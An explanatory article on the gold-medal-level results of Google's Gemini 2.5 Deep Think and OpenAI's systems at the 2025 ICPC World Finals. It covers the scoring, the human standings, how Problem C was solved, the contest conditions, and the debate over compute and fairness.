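# Gemini's gold-medal-level result at the 2025 ICPC World Finals

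## The contest, its scoring and the human results

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is an annual competition in which teams of three university students write programs to solve algorithmic problems within a time limit. Its final round, the ICPC World Finals, took place in Baku, Azerbaijan, on 4 September 2025, with 139 teams and twelve problems. On 17 September, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that an advanced version of its model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved ten of the twelve problems, including one that no team in Baku had solved. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced the same day that its AI had solved all twelve. Ticong (2025) reported both scores in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest*.

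Google described its result as "gold-medal level", meaning that its score would have earned a human team a gold medal. The official ranking includes only the student teams, and the AI systems received no medals.

### Who competes, and what they have to write

The contest grew out of a 1970 competition at Texas A&M University and held its first finals in 1977. Students now qualify through local and regional rounds, and each university can send only one team to the finals. Bill Poucher, the president of the ICPC Foundation, said more than 63,000 students from over 3,300 universities had competed for a place in Baku, according to Report's *ADA University ranked among ICPC's strongest universities* (2025). A fact sheet from ICPC (2025) gives a higher figure of 73,083, which includes workshops and outreach contests. By Poucher's count, about one entrant in 150 reached the finals. Nobody may compete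 in more than two World Finals, so the field consists of very good students and excludes the older professionals who dominate some other programming contests.

Each problem is a short English text that describes a task, specifies the input and output formats, and gives one or two samples. The team submits a program in Java, C, C++, Kotlin or Python 3, and the judges run it on test data that the team never sees. The program must give correct output on every test, within the problem's time limit and a memory limit of 2 GB (ICPC, 2025). Only a program that passes every test counts as an accepted solution and scores. If a program is rejected, the team learns only whether it failed to compile, crashed, ran too long or gave a wrong answer.

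Problem J, Stacking Cups, is an example of one of the easier problems in Baku. *ICPC 2025* (2026), an online archive of solutions, reproduces the statement. There are n cups with heights of 1, 3, 5 cm and so on, each with a base 1 cm thick, and every cup fits inside every larger one. The program reads n and a target height h. It must print an order for stacking all the cups that makes the tower exactly h cm tall, or print "impossible" if there is none. For four cups and a target of 9 cm, the order 7, 3, 5, 1 works. The 3 cm cup sits inside the 7 cm cup, the 5 cm cup rests on the 3 cm cup and reaches a height of 9 cm, and the 1 cm cup fits inside the 5 cm cup.

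With four cups, a program could try all 24 orders. But n can be as large as 200,000, the time limit is two seconds, and even twenty cups have more than two quintillion orders, so the team has to find some structure in the problem before writing code. The lowest possible tower is 2n − 1 cm, with everything nested inside the largest cup, and the tallest is n² cm, with the cups stacked from smallest to largest. Some heights in between are impossible. For example, three cups can make 5, 6, 8 or 9 cm, but not 7. The archive's solution rearranges any stack into a standard form of the same height, which reduces the puzzle to choosing distinct numbers with a given sum. The work then grows in proportion to n. A program that didn't handle the impossible heights would pass both published samples, and the team would learn of the mistake when the judges rejected it.

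The three students share one computer, so they have to keep deciding who types and which ideas stay on paper for now. ICPC's *Programming Environment*, which the organisers wrote for the next finals by updating the Baku version, specifies a Linux workstation with no internet connection and with the AI tools in the code editors disabled. Students may not use calculators or stored code, but they get the standard documentation for Java and C++, and each team may use three printed copies of a reference document prepared in advance. ICPC Northern Eurasia's *Team Reference Documents at Northern Eurasia Finals* limits that document to 25 pages at one of the regional championships.

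### How the scoring works

The rules that ICPC set for Baku rank teams first by the number of problems solved. Total time breaks ties among the leading teams, and lower is better:

total time = sum, over the solved problems, of (minutes from the start to the accepted submission + 20 × earlier rejected attempts)

Teams receive no penalty for attempts that fail to compile or for failed attempts at a problem they never solve. A team that tries a very hard problem without solving it therefore loses only the time it spent.

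St. Petersburg State University won, solving eleven problems. The table shows the university's row from the final scoreboard (ICPC, 2025), along with the number of teams that solved each problem.

| Problem | Teams that solved it | Winner's accepted submission (minute) | Winner's rejected attempts | Minutes counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: A-Skewed Reasoning | 45 | 255 | 1 | 275 |
| B: Blackboard Game | 8 | 53 | 1 | 73 |
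| C: Bride of Pipe Stream | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| D: Buggy Rover | 138 | 37 | 0 | 37 |
| E: Delivery | 20 | 150 | 2 | 190 |
| F: Herding Cats | 135 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| G: Lava Moat | 2 | 298 | 2 | 338 |
| H: Score Values | 66 | 195 | 1 | 215 |
| I: Slot Machine | 135 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| J: Stacking Cups | 128 | 81 | 1 | 101 |
| K: Treasure Map | 72 | 128 | 2 | 168 |
| L: Walking on Sunshine | 138 | 19 | 0 | 19 |
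| Total | 887 | 1,278 | 10 | 1,478 |

The acceptance times add up to 1,278 minutes, and ten rejected attempts add another 200, for a total of 1,478. This exceeds the contest's 300 minutes because the time for each problem is counted from the start of the contest, and these times are then summed. A solution near the end therefore adds almost 300 minutes by itself. Problem G, with its two rejections, added 338.

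St. Petersburg won the title by solving problem G on its third attempt, two minutes before the end. That gave it eleven solved problems to the University of Tokyo's ten, and time only separates teams that have solved the same number. Without G, St. Petersburg would also have had ten, but its time of 1,140 minutes would have left it 24 minutes behind Tokyo's 1,116.

### The human standings

Only three teams solved ten problems or more. Beijing Jiaotong University finished third, behind St. Petersburg and Tokyo, with ten in 1,425 minutes. Penalties explain part of its gap to Tokyo, because it had seven rejected attempts on problems it later solved and Tokyo had one. Beijing Jiaotong also had one rejected attempt on Problem C, which did not affect its score.

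The next fourteen teams each solved nine problems. The ICPC gives gold medals to the top four teams, silver to the next four and bronze to the four after that, so total time decided which of the fourteen won medals. Tsinghua University took the last gold with 865 minutes, and Peking University took silver with 887. The 22-minute gap was slightly more than the penalty for one rejected attempt. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also won silver, while five of the teams with nine problems won no medal.

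| Rank | Team | Problems solved | Total time (minutes) | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | St. Petersburg State University | 11 | 1,478 | Gold |
| 2 | University of Tokyo | 10 | 1,116 | Gold |
| 3 | Beijing Jiaotong University | 10 | 1,425 | Gold |
| 4 | Tsinghua University | 9 | 865 | Gold |
| 5 | Peking University | 9 | 887 | Silver |

An extra team in Baku would have won gold by solving nine problems with a total time under 865 minutes, or by solving ten in any time. The median team solved six.

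The problems varied widely in difficulty. All but one of the 139 teams solved D, and all but one solved L, which Beijing Jiaotong finished in the sixth minute. Only eight teams solved B. St. Petersburg solved it after 53 minutes, and the next team did so in minute 159. Only St. Petersburg and the National University of Singapore, which finished 25th overall with eight problems, solved G, and no team solved C.

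No team solved C, but only four teams submitted a program for it, once each, whereas G received 31 submissions. Each team had five hours and one computer for the whole contest, so it had to choose which problems to work on. The result therefore shows that C was out of reach under contest conditions, but it is much weaker evidence about whether strong students could have solved C with the whole afternoon to spend on it.

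Teams made 1,877 submissions in all, and slightly fewer than half passed. The 2025 results are still the most recent human results from a World Finals, since ICPC lists the next one, in Dubai, for April 2027.

### Reasoning models, and AI in contests before Baku

Gemini is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. For the problem Stacking Cups, such a model might write out an idea, try it on four cups, and start again if it fails, before producing a program.

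Reinforcement learning is one way to train this behaviour. The model tries many tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Programming suits this method because a computer can score the code by running it on a set of tests and counting how many it passes.

Test-time compute is the computing power used to answer a question, as distinct from the power used to train the model. Working through more steps uses more of it, as does working along several lines at once. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describe how Google's Deep Think mode also lets Gemini explore several possible solutions in parallel and combine them before giving a final answer.

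AI systems improved greatly at competition mathematics within a single year. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils, two specialised Google DeepMind systems called AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, enough for silver. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, which a computer can check, and the computation took two to three days. In July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. It worked directly from the official wording, wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language without those formal tools, and finished within the contest's limit of four and a half hours.

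The IMO's own coordinators graded Gemini's answers by the same standards they apply to students. They approved only the answers, not the system that produced them. Google had prepared that system for the IMO with additional reinforcement learning, a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, and some general hints on how to approach the contest. OpenAI reported the same 35 points for its own model, but as Ticong noted, its graders were three former medallists who worked independently of the organisers.

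The record in programming was more mixed. The AtCoder World Tour Finals, held every year in Tokyo, bring together a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers and have two divisions. In the heuristic division, contestants try to score as high as they can on an open-ended task. The algorithmic division is much closer to the ICPC and asks for efficient programs that compute exact answers to mathematically hard problems. In the 2025 heuristic final, an OpenAI model led for most of the ten hours but finished second, narrowly behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the algorithmic division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

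AtCoder's algorithmic finalists are a stronger field than the students at the ICPC, so a model could fall short at the AtCoder finals in Tokyo and still do well at the ICPC in Baku. Even so, AI had achieved the least on exact algorithmic problems in summer 2025. That had changed by the 2026 AtCoder finals, where an OpenAI system won both divisions.

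## How Gemini solved ten problems, including one that no team solved

In Google's own account of the run, *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, Lin and Cheng (2025) reported that Gemini solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. On the ICPC scoreboard, no human team had more than four accepted solutions after 45 minutes, and St. Petersburg, the first to reach eight, took 150 minutes. But Gemini solved no more problems in the last two of its five hours, while St. Petersburg solved three more in that part of the contest.

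Gemini solved ten problems with a total time of 677 minutes, according to Google. That would have placed it second among the university teams, behind St. Petersburg, which solved eleven, and ahead of Tokyo, which solved ten in 1,116 minutes. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025) put OpenAI first and Google second, which is right only if each company is compared with the students separately. In a single table, OpenAI would come first with twelve problems, St. Petersburg second with eleven and Gemini third with ten.

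### Submissions and penalties

Lin and Cheng don't say whether the 677 minutes include the 20-minute penalties for rejected attempts, but their other figures make it likely that they do. Problem C took less than half an hour, the seven other early problems took at most 45 minutes each, and the last two took at most 180 each. Those limits add up to 30 + 315 + 360 = 705 minutes. Without penalties, Gemini could have reached 677 only if nearly every solution had taken close to its maximum time.

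The number of submissions supports the same conclusion. In a discussion that jonathanirvings started on Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, one commenter used figures from the companies' tweets to count 17 submissions for Gemini's ten problems. If all seven rejected programs were for problems that Gemini later solved, they added 140 minutes to its total time. That leaves 537 minutes for the solutions, which fits the reported times comfortably.

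Gemini would still rank second even if Google's total of 677 minutes left out the penalties and timed each solution from Gemini's own start, ten minutes after the students'. Adding 140 minutes of penalties and ten minutes for each of the ten solved problems gives 917 minutes, which is 199 fewer than Tokyo's total.

Seventeen submissions is also an ordinary number for a team that solved ten problems, so Gemini did not get its score by submitting many guesses. Beijing Jiaotong made 18 and Tokyo made 11.

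### What Google disclosed about the method

Lin and Cheng credit the result to advances at every stage, from initial training to how the model works on a question, and describe two of them. During reinforcement learning, Gemini practised on some of the hardest programming problems available and learned from the results of its attempts. In the contest, Google ran several Gemini agents, which are models that can use software tools as well as write text, on a problem. Each agent proposed its own solution and used a terminal, a text window for running programs, to execute code and tests. The agents then revised their solutions based on all the attempts, including failed ones.

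Running code helps a lot in a contest where only fully correct programs score. For Stacking Cups, an agent could write a slow program that tries every order of five or six cups, then compare its answers with those of the fast program the agent plans to submit. The comparison would reveal a mistake about the impossible heights within seconds, even though the published samples don't. Student teams can do this too, but it ties up their only computer. Google did not specify which tests Gemini's agents ran.

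It also did not disclose how many agents worked on each problem, how many programs they wrote, how they chose which to submit or how much computing power they used. Lin and Cheng mention "novel" reinforcement learning techniques and thank six competitive programming experts for "insights", but describe neither the techniques nor the insights. The ICPC confirmed that the submitted solutions were complete and accepted, but did not review the system that produced them.

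Two later papers on Nemotron, a family of models from the chipmaker Nvidia, used the twelve problems from Baku and show why the number of programs matters. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports ten solved, as many as Gemini, with up to 1,000 generated programs per problem. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, gave the same model one try per problem, and 42% of its programs passed, equivalent to about five problems.

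Ficek and colleagues also trained two models, Nano-CC and the much larger Ultra-CC, and ran them with a procedure called GenCorrect. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem. GenCorrect sorts them into groups of similar programs and submits one from each group, ten in all. It then gives the model the verdicts before the next round.

| System | Problems solved with one program each (average) | Problems solved with many programs each |
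|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Nano-CC | 6.1 | 8.6 after one round, 9.4 after five |
| Ultra-CC | 6.9 | 9.0 after one round, 9.6 after five |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (advanced version) | Not disclosed | 10, number of programs not disclosed |

Extra attempts therefore added roughly three to five problems to these models' scores. They probably raised Gemini's score too, but Google has published nothing that shows by how much.

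Gemini's 17 submissions suggest that it was good at telling right programs from wrong ones. Nemotron-Cascade 2 needed up to 100 submissions for eight of the ten problems it solved, and more for the other two. Its paper claims only fourth place, presumably because so many rejected attempts would have ranked it behind every human team that also solved ten. Gemini either wrote few wrong programs or discarded most of them before submitting.

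The contribution of reinforcement learning is just as hard for outsiders to judge. Ficek and colleagues measured it for Nano-CC. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model raised the share of single programs that passed from 16.9% to 47.3%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 51.0%. Google may have gained far more from reinforcement learning, but it published no such breakdown.

Gemini's result is less open to doubts about training data than these later ones, because Gemini worked on the problems on the day of the contest, when they were new. Ficek and colleagues removed the twelve problems from their own training data, but they built on models released after the contest, whose makers could have trained them on the published problems and solutions.

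Lin and Cheng write that a similar version of Gemini also reached gold-medal level on the 2023 and 2024 World Finals, and that it performed as well as the world's top 20 competitive programmers. If so, the Baku result was not just luck in which problems were set. But these tests are much weaker evidence than the live run, because both older problem sets had been public for some time and Google did not report the scores or conditions, or explain how it had kept the solutions out of the training data.

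### Problem C: filling the reservoirs

Problem C, Bride of Pipe Stream, is about a liquid that flows downhill through a network. The official statement, which *ICPC 2025* reproduces, has three kinds of parts:

- Stations. All the liquid enters at the top station. Each station can divide what it receives among its outgoing ducts in any proportion.
- Ducts. Each duct passes its liquid to lower stations and reservoirs in fixed percentages, and some of it may leak away.
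- Reservoirs. There are at most three, and the aim is to fill them all as quickly as possible.

The reservoir that fills slowest determines when all of them are full, so the program must maximize the smallest inflow. It prints that inflow as a percentage of the liquid entering the network. A network can have 10,000 stations and 20,000 ducts, and every station can split its flow in infinitely many ways, so no program can try all the settings.

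In a small example, one station receives one unit of liquid and has two ducts. The first leads to reservoir A and loses nothing, while the second leads to reservoir B and loses half of what it carries. If the station sends x units towards A, then A receives x and B receives (1 − x)/2. Raising one inflow lowers the other, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. That happens at x = 1/3, where each reservoir receives 1/3 of a unit.

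With thousands of stations, nobody can balance the inflows by hand like this. Gemini's solution, as Lin and Cheng describe it, begins by giving each reservoir i a "priority value" pᵢ. These values are nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If fᵢ is the inflow to reservoir i, then Σpᵢfᵢ is a weighted average of the inflows. For any given flow, this average is lowest when all the weight is on the reservoir that receives least, and it then equals that reservoir's inflow. The task is therefore to find the maximum, over all flows f, of the minimum, over all weights p, of this average.

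The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 in founding the theory of games, allows the program to reverse the order:

max over f of min over p of Σpᵢfᵢ = min over p of max over f of Σpᵢfᵢ

A weighted average can never be lower than the smallest inflow, so the right-hand side cannot be lower than the left. The two sides are equal under the theorem's conditions, which this problem meets. The average is linear in the flows and in the weights, and a mixture of two possible flows is also possible because every station can mix its settings.

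In the small network, let p be the weight on A and 1 − p the weight on B. A unit sent to A is worth p, and a unit sent towards B is worth (1 − p)/2. Once the weights are fixed, splitting the flow gains nothing, so the station sends everything to whichever side is worth more.

| Weight on A (p) | Value of sending everything to A | Value of sending everything towards B | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
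| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The lowest number in the last column is 1/3, the same answer as before. The program found it without working out how to set the gates, and the contest requires only the percentage.

The reversal pays off because the inner task, finding the best flow for fixed weights, is now easy even in a huge network. It suits dynamic programming, a technique that solves the small parts of a problem first, stores the answers and builds the larger ones from them. The program starts at the lowest station and works upwards. At each station it calculates what a unit of liquid is worth in each duct, using the weights of the reservoirs and the stored values of the lower stations, and keeps the highest figure:

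value of station i = max over its ducts of (Σ share to reservoir j × pⱼ + Σ share to station k × value of station k)

The first official sample has two stations and three reservoirs, X, Y and Z. The top station's first duct sends 80% to X and 10% to Y. Its second duct sends 30% to Y and 40% to the lower station, which passes everything on to Z. With weights of 0.2 for X, 0.8 for Y and 0 for Z, the lower station is worth 0. The first duct is worth 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the second is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. No other weights give a lower maximum, so the answer is 24%, which matches the sample output. Z gets zero weight because it isn't a bottleneck, as it receives 28% when X and Y each receive 24%.

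The program still has to find the right weights. The best value is a convex function of the weights, meaning that its graph is shaped like a bowl, with only one dip, so ternary search can find the lowest point. The search tests two points that divide the range into thirds and discards the outer third next to the higher result. In the small network, the first two tests, at p = 1/3 and p = 2/3, give 1/3 and 2/3, so the search discards everything above 2/3 and repeats the process on the rest. About 46 rounds narrow the range to less than a hundred-millionth of its original width, which is precise enough for the judges.

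The three reservoirs' weights must sum to 1, so only two can be chosen freely. Gemini therefore nested one search inside another. The outer search picks a value for the first weight, and the inner search finds the best second weight for that value. The archive's solution uses the same method with a slightly more efficient search and runs the dynamic program about 6,700 times. For the largest networks, that takes over a billion small calculations, which a fast compiled language can finish in the 12 seconds allowed.

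Each of these tools is standard. The hard part is seeing that the question about pipes can be turned into a more manageable one about weights, and Gemini did so in under half an hour. The human result is a poor measure of how hard that step is, because only four teams tried C: gold medallists Beijing Jiaotong and Tsinghua, and two teams that finished 32nd and 78th.

### The two problems Gemini missed

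The two problems Gemini failed to solve were reportedly B and G. That fits Lin and Cheng's remark that the best human and AI solutions together would have covered all twelve. St. Petersburg solved eleven problems, including B and G, and Gemini solved the remaining one, C.

Problem B, Blackboard Game, is a two-player game that a teacher invented to explain prime factorisation, according to *Competitive Programming* (2026), the index of the same archive. The board holds the numbers from 1 to n, and the first player circles an even one. Starting with the second player, they then take turns moving the circle to another number on the board by multiplying or dividing by a prime, erasing the number they leave. Whoever cannot move loses. With the numbers 1 to 3, the first player circles 2, the second has to move to 1, the first moves to 3, and the second cannot move. The program must decide which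 player can force a win and, if it is the first, give a winning opening move.

The answer to B is short. Most of the successful teams opened with twice a prime from a particular range. A team can prove that this works, or it can have a computer play out small games and look for a pattern. The second approach takes up a lot of time on the one computer that three students share, but it should have suited agents that could run code freely, so it is surprising that Gemini missed B. Solving it didn't require a top team, since the eight that did included the University of Chicago, which finished 47th, and Brigham Young University, which finished 63rd.

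Problem G, Lava Moat, gives the program a landscape made of triangles and asks for the shortest moat that crosses it from west to east at a constant height. The first accepted solution came after 270 minutes, but as with C, few teams tried the problem. Only seven submitted a program, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign made 16 of the 31 submissions without solving it.

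## OpenAI's perfect score, and whether the AI systems sat the same contest

OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems, one more than St. Petersburg and two more than Gemini. According to a company statement that VentureBeat (2025) reproduced, the system solved eleven problems on the first submission and needed nine submissions for the hardest, for a total of 20. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology also made 20 submissions and solved nine problems, according to UT Austin's (2025) copy of the scoreboard.

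Eight rejected programs on a solved problem would have added 160 penalty minutes to a human team's time. That penalty could not have changed OpenAI's place, because no human team solved all twelve problems.

### Two models, one of them unreleased

Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI said in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote candidate programs, and that the experimental model chose which ones to submit. GPT-5, which was already available to the public, wrote the accepted programs for eleven problems, and the experimental model wrote the twelfth.

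GPT-5 produced correct programs for eleven problems, as many as St. Petersburg solved. That count doesn't show how many GPT-5 could have solved by itself, because the stronger model picked the correct programs out of GPT-5's output. OpenAI did not report how many wrong ones the stronger model rejected.

Ahmed El-Kishky, the research lead, gave more detail in a podcast interview, which Crouse (2025) summarised in *How OpenAI Trained to Beat the World's Best Coders*. El-Kishky said that a small team travelled to Azerbaijan, nervous about the outcome, and spent long nights on a dry run a week before the finals. He said that GPT-5 was faster but the experimental model was more powerful. OpenAI would not release the experimental model, he said, though its research might contribute to later ones.

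Crouse writes that the experimental model solved the last problem on its second attempt, which seems to contradict the figure of nine submissions. Both figures could be right if GPT-5 wrote the first seven submissions. Otherwise, nine is the safer number because it comes from OpenAI's written statement.

OpenAI's models could compile and test their programs in an isolated sandbox but had no internet access. El-Kishky confirmed this ten days after the announcement, and Willison added his confirmation to an earlier note. At the mathematical olympiad in July, neither OpenAI's model nor Google's had used such tools.

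Rohaninejad also wrote that OpenAI "did not train any model specifically for the ICPC". This claim rules out a special ICPC model, but OpenAI's models could still have been trained heavily on competitive programming, including old ICPC problems. Lin and Cheng make no such claim for Gemini.

### The conditions side by side

OpenAI said that its system competed under the same conditions as the students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). In its own wording, as VentureBeat gives it, OpenAI claimed only the same five hours, the same PDF of problems, and identical judging at the same time as the teams. It did not claim to have used the same hardware.

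The ICPC's page about the run apparently described looser conditions. Commenters in the Codeforces discussion that jonathanirvings started quoted it as saying that OpenAI "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment" and as mentioning a "special AI test environment added to the Local Judge", the judging system to which OpenAI submitted its programs. The first quotation could refer to the single computer, the penalty rules or something else. Some rules had to be loosened because the students' environment bans AI tools.

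The known facts don't support the sharp contrast that one of those commenters drew between the two companies' contests. The commenter suspected OpenAI of arranging an easier contest and thought Google's was close to a copy of the real one. Lin and Cheng say that Gemini followed ICPC rules under the organisers' guidance, but its several agents could all run code, while a student team has one computer.

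| Condition | Student teams | Gemini | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Contest hall in Baku | Remote, online | AI track on site; location of the computers undisclosed |
| Start | Official start | Ten minutes later | Exact start undisclosed |
| Time allowed | Five hours | Five hours | Five hours |
| Problems | Official English statements | Same problems, input format undisclosed | Same PDF |
| Judging | ICPC judges' hidden tests | ICPC confirmed the solutions as accepted | ICPC Local Judge, alongside the teams |
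| Tools | Code editors, standard documentation, short printed reference; no internet | Terminals for running code; internet access undisclosed | Code sandbox; no internet |
| Hardware | One computer for three people | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Rejected attempts | 20 minutes each on solved problems | Probably included in Google's 677 minutes | Eight, worth 160 minutes under the teams' rules |
| People's role | Three students do all the work | Experts gave "insights"; role during the contest undisclosed | Staff in Baku; a model chose the submissions |

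The ten-minute delay made no practical difference to Gemini's score, since it solved nothing in its last two hours.

Accounts differ on whether the companies entered the contest. TechSpot wrote that neither had officially taken part and called the results "internal tests", while OpenAI said it had "officially competed in the onsite AI track". TechSpot is right that neither company was an entrant in the championship, but "internal tests" is misleading because the organisers' own system judged the programs during the contest.

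### What the ICPC confirmed

The ICPC confirmed that Gemini's solutions were complete and accepted, but Lin and Cheng note that this confirmation did not cover Google's system, its processes or the underlying model. It is still good evidence for the score, because the judging does not depend on who wrote a program. Both companies also published their solutions for other programmers to study. But a correct program does not show how many copies of a model worked on it, how many drafts they discarded, or whether a person stepped in.

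The ICPC's page credited OpenAI's models with solving all twelve problems "under ICPC oversight", according to a commenter on jonathanirvings's thread who quoted the phrase and wondered what the oversight had involved. Oversight could mean judging the programs or watching the people and machines that produce them.

Jelani Nelson, a Berkeley computer scientist who has coached ICPC teams, told reporters that it was impressive for "a purely AI system with no human in the loop" to do so well, according to TechSpot. The companies' descriptions are consistent with that. On Codeforces, though, one reader took Google's announcement to mean that a team of people had used Gemini, and another drew the opposite conclusion about the two companies. There is no evidence that anyone helped either system during the contest, but the claim that nobody did rests on the companies' accounts, not on an outside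 check.

### The case against comparing the systems with students

Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, raised several objections in a long debate. One, called amluto, found the results very impressive but argued that the models were not competing on the same terms as humans, comparing their massive computing power to giving a human team a week instead of five hours.

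The number of copies matters so much because a company with enough computers can work on every problem until the end, while the students have to choose among them. Three students have 15 hours of thinking time between them and five hours on their computer. Twelve copies of a model, one for each problem, would have 60 hours of each, and a hundred copies per problem would have 6,000.

Parallel work also distorts the total time. Suppose that each of ten problems takes 30 minutes. A contestant who solves them one after another finishes at minutes 30, 60, 90 and so on up to 300, for a total of 1,650. A system that works on all ten at once finishes them all at minute 30, for a total of 300. The system's total is less than a fifth of the contestant's, although both are equally fast on each problem. Real teams fall in between, because one student can think about a problem while another types.

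Google has not disclosed whether Gemini worked on all the problems at once, but it probably worked on many at once, since it solved eight in 45 minutes. Its total time of 677 minutes, against Tokyo's 1,116, is therefore poor evidence that it solved individual problems faster. Without that time advantage, Gemini might have ranked below Tokyo, and perhaps below Beijing Jiaotong too, but its ten solved problems would still have been enough for gold.

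OpenAI's run shows similar signs of parallel work. A sceptic on Codeforces thought it absurd that the system had finished problem C before problem L, which was one of the two easiest. Another commenter replied that OpenAI could have used a separate copy of the system for each problem, which would also explain why the submissions came so close together.

The second objection is about memory. A language model has absorbed a large share of the programming material on the internet, while the students bring a short printed document and must type in anything they use from it. One commenter in the longer Hacker News thread considered this a bigger problem than computing power, and compared it to chess programs using tables of solved endgames, which human players may not consult during a game.

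TechSpot reported that Bartek Klin, an ICPC coach at Oxford, pointed to teamwork as a further difference, because human teams have to work out how to collaborate and AI systems do not. Copies of a model may need software to coordinate them, but they don't have to take turns at a keyboard.

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of artificial intelligence at Oxford, called Gemini's achievement impressive but asked how much computing power it had needed. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that Google declined to say. Google confirmed only that the system had used more computing power than an average subscriber to its $250-a-month AI Ultra service could get with the lightweight version of Deep Think. The true figure could be slightly higher than that or thousands of times higher.

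OpenAI gave no figure either, and the public version of GPT-5 did not reproduce its result in one informal test. A Hacker News user called JohnKemeny gave it Problem A, which 45 student teams had solved. It worked for almost eight minutes and returned a placeholder instead of a solution. The user reported only one try, apparently with the app choosing the model settings automatically, so the test is weak evidence of GPT-5's limits. It does suggest that the contest system's extra attempts, longer reasoning or better selection of answers made a large difference.

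OpenAI said it used "no bespoke test-time harness", meaning no custom software to run the models and handle their answers. Some software still had to run two models and pass their programs to the one that chose among them. The Decoder reported that, for OpenAI's AtCoder win in 2026, one of the company's researchers described a model with a small harness for scaling up test-time compute, and even a simple harness can use a great deal of computing power.

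### The case for equal time on new problems

Defenders of the comparison reply that a contest already has an obvious common measure, which is time. The Hacker News commenter krisoft argued for giving the computer the same time as the humans and first finding out whether it can solve these problems at all within that limit. In krisoft's view, how much energy it uses and how much faster it could become are later questions. Several others compared the run to an early race between a car and a horse, in which the car's engine was an unfair advantage but also the reason the race mattered.

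This argument is strongest on the point that computing power alone does not solve the problems. One objector imagined endless monkeys at typewriters eventually producing a correct program, but somebody would still have to identify it. OpenAI's system submitted a correct program on its first attempt for eleven problems, so however many drafts it wrote, it could tell good ones from bad ones without the judges' help.

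Extra time would not have been enough for most people either. Amluto had claimed that a week and a copy of the pre-contest internet should be enough for gold. Another commenter, paladin314159, replied that the average computer science student couldn't solve the harder ICPC problems even in a week. A third, bubblyworld, had trained with a team for months and solved three problems out of twelve. These are anecdotes, but the scoreboard supports them, since even the median finalist solved only six.

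The defenders note that students also learn from past problems, and that the best students know the standard algorithms by heart. A former finalist wrote that coding those algorithms is fairly easy by the time a team reaches the finals, and that the hard part is recognising which one solves the problem. If so, memorising more algorithms helps less than it seems to. The former finalist still agreed with amluto that time pressure affects the models much less than it does people.

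The memory objection is the weaker of the two. Contestants may use anything they remember, and the problems were new, so although a model knows far more than a student, it still had to apply that knowledge to unfamiliar questions. The objection about computing power is harder to answer because the rules limit computers as well as time. Using the same time limit was a fair test of whether the AI systems could do the work in an afternoon, and both passed, but not of whether they were better contestants than the students.

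The commenter modeless, who defended the result, argued that only clock time and cost matter, not the number of copies. Neither company has published the cost, and modeless took this as a sign that it was "probably outrageous", though likely to fall fast.

### Which disclosures would settle the matter

The most useful disclosure would be each system's score at several levels of computing power, with the cost of each. If one copy of Gemini on one machine had solved nine or ten problems in five hours, the complaint about hardware would be much weaker. If it had solved only five, the average for Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 with a single program per problem, most of the gap between an ordinary finalist and a gold medallist would have come from making many attempts and choosing among them. The companies could run this test after the contest, provided they used the same models and settings.

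The companies would also need to publish how many copies of the model they ran and how many candidate programs they generated for each problem, and how they chose between those programs. A complete log of the five hours, including the instructions given to the models and anything staff did, would show whether people had helped. To address the dispute about memorization, the companies could list the contest material in their training data and check it for problems closely resembling the twelve in the contest.

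The ICPC could clear up the rest by publishing the rules of its AI track. A commenter on Hacker News asked for this, and also wanted the organisers to require companies to publish their methods, even if AI firms are welcome sponsors. Both companies had stands at the finals, according to Baku Convention Center's *The 49th ICPC World Finals Baku 2025* (2025). The stands are not evidence of favourable treatment, but published rules would let outsiders judge the conditions for themselves.

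## What the result showed about machine reasoning

Quoc Le, a vice president of Google DeepMind, made the largest claim for the result, calling it "a historic moment towards AGI", according to TechSpot. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that Le also compared the result to IBM's Deep Blue beating the world chess champion in 1997 and DeepMind's AlphaGo beating a leading Go player in 2016. He expected such progress to carry over to the design of drugs and computer chips, which also requires exact algorithms and mathematical invention.

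Before the details were public, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, told the Guardian he thought claims that the result was epoch-making were overblown. But he granted that it might show progress in the accuracy of AI-written code, since an ICPC program has to pass tests to score.

Jelani Nelson was impressed that AI had achieved this result unaided, and said a prediction of it would have seemed unbelievable a few years earlier. Bartek Klin doubted that success in a speed contest carries over to practical software work, where the hardest problems "take half a year to think about".

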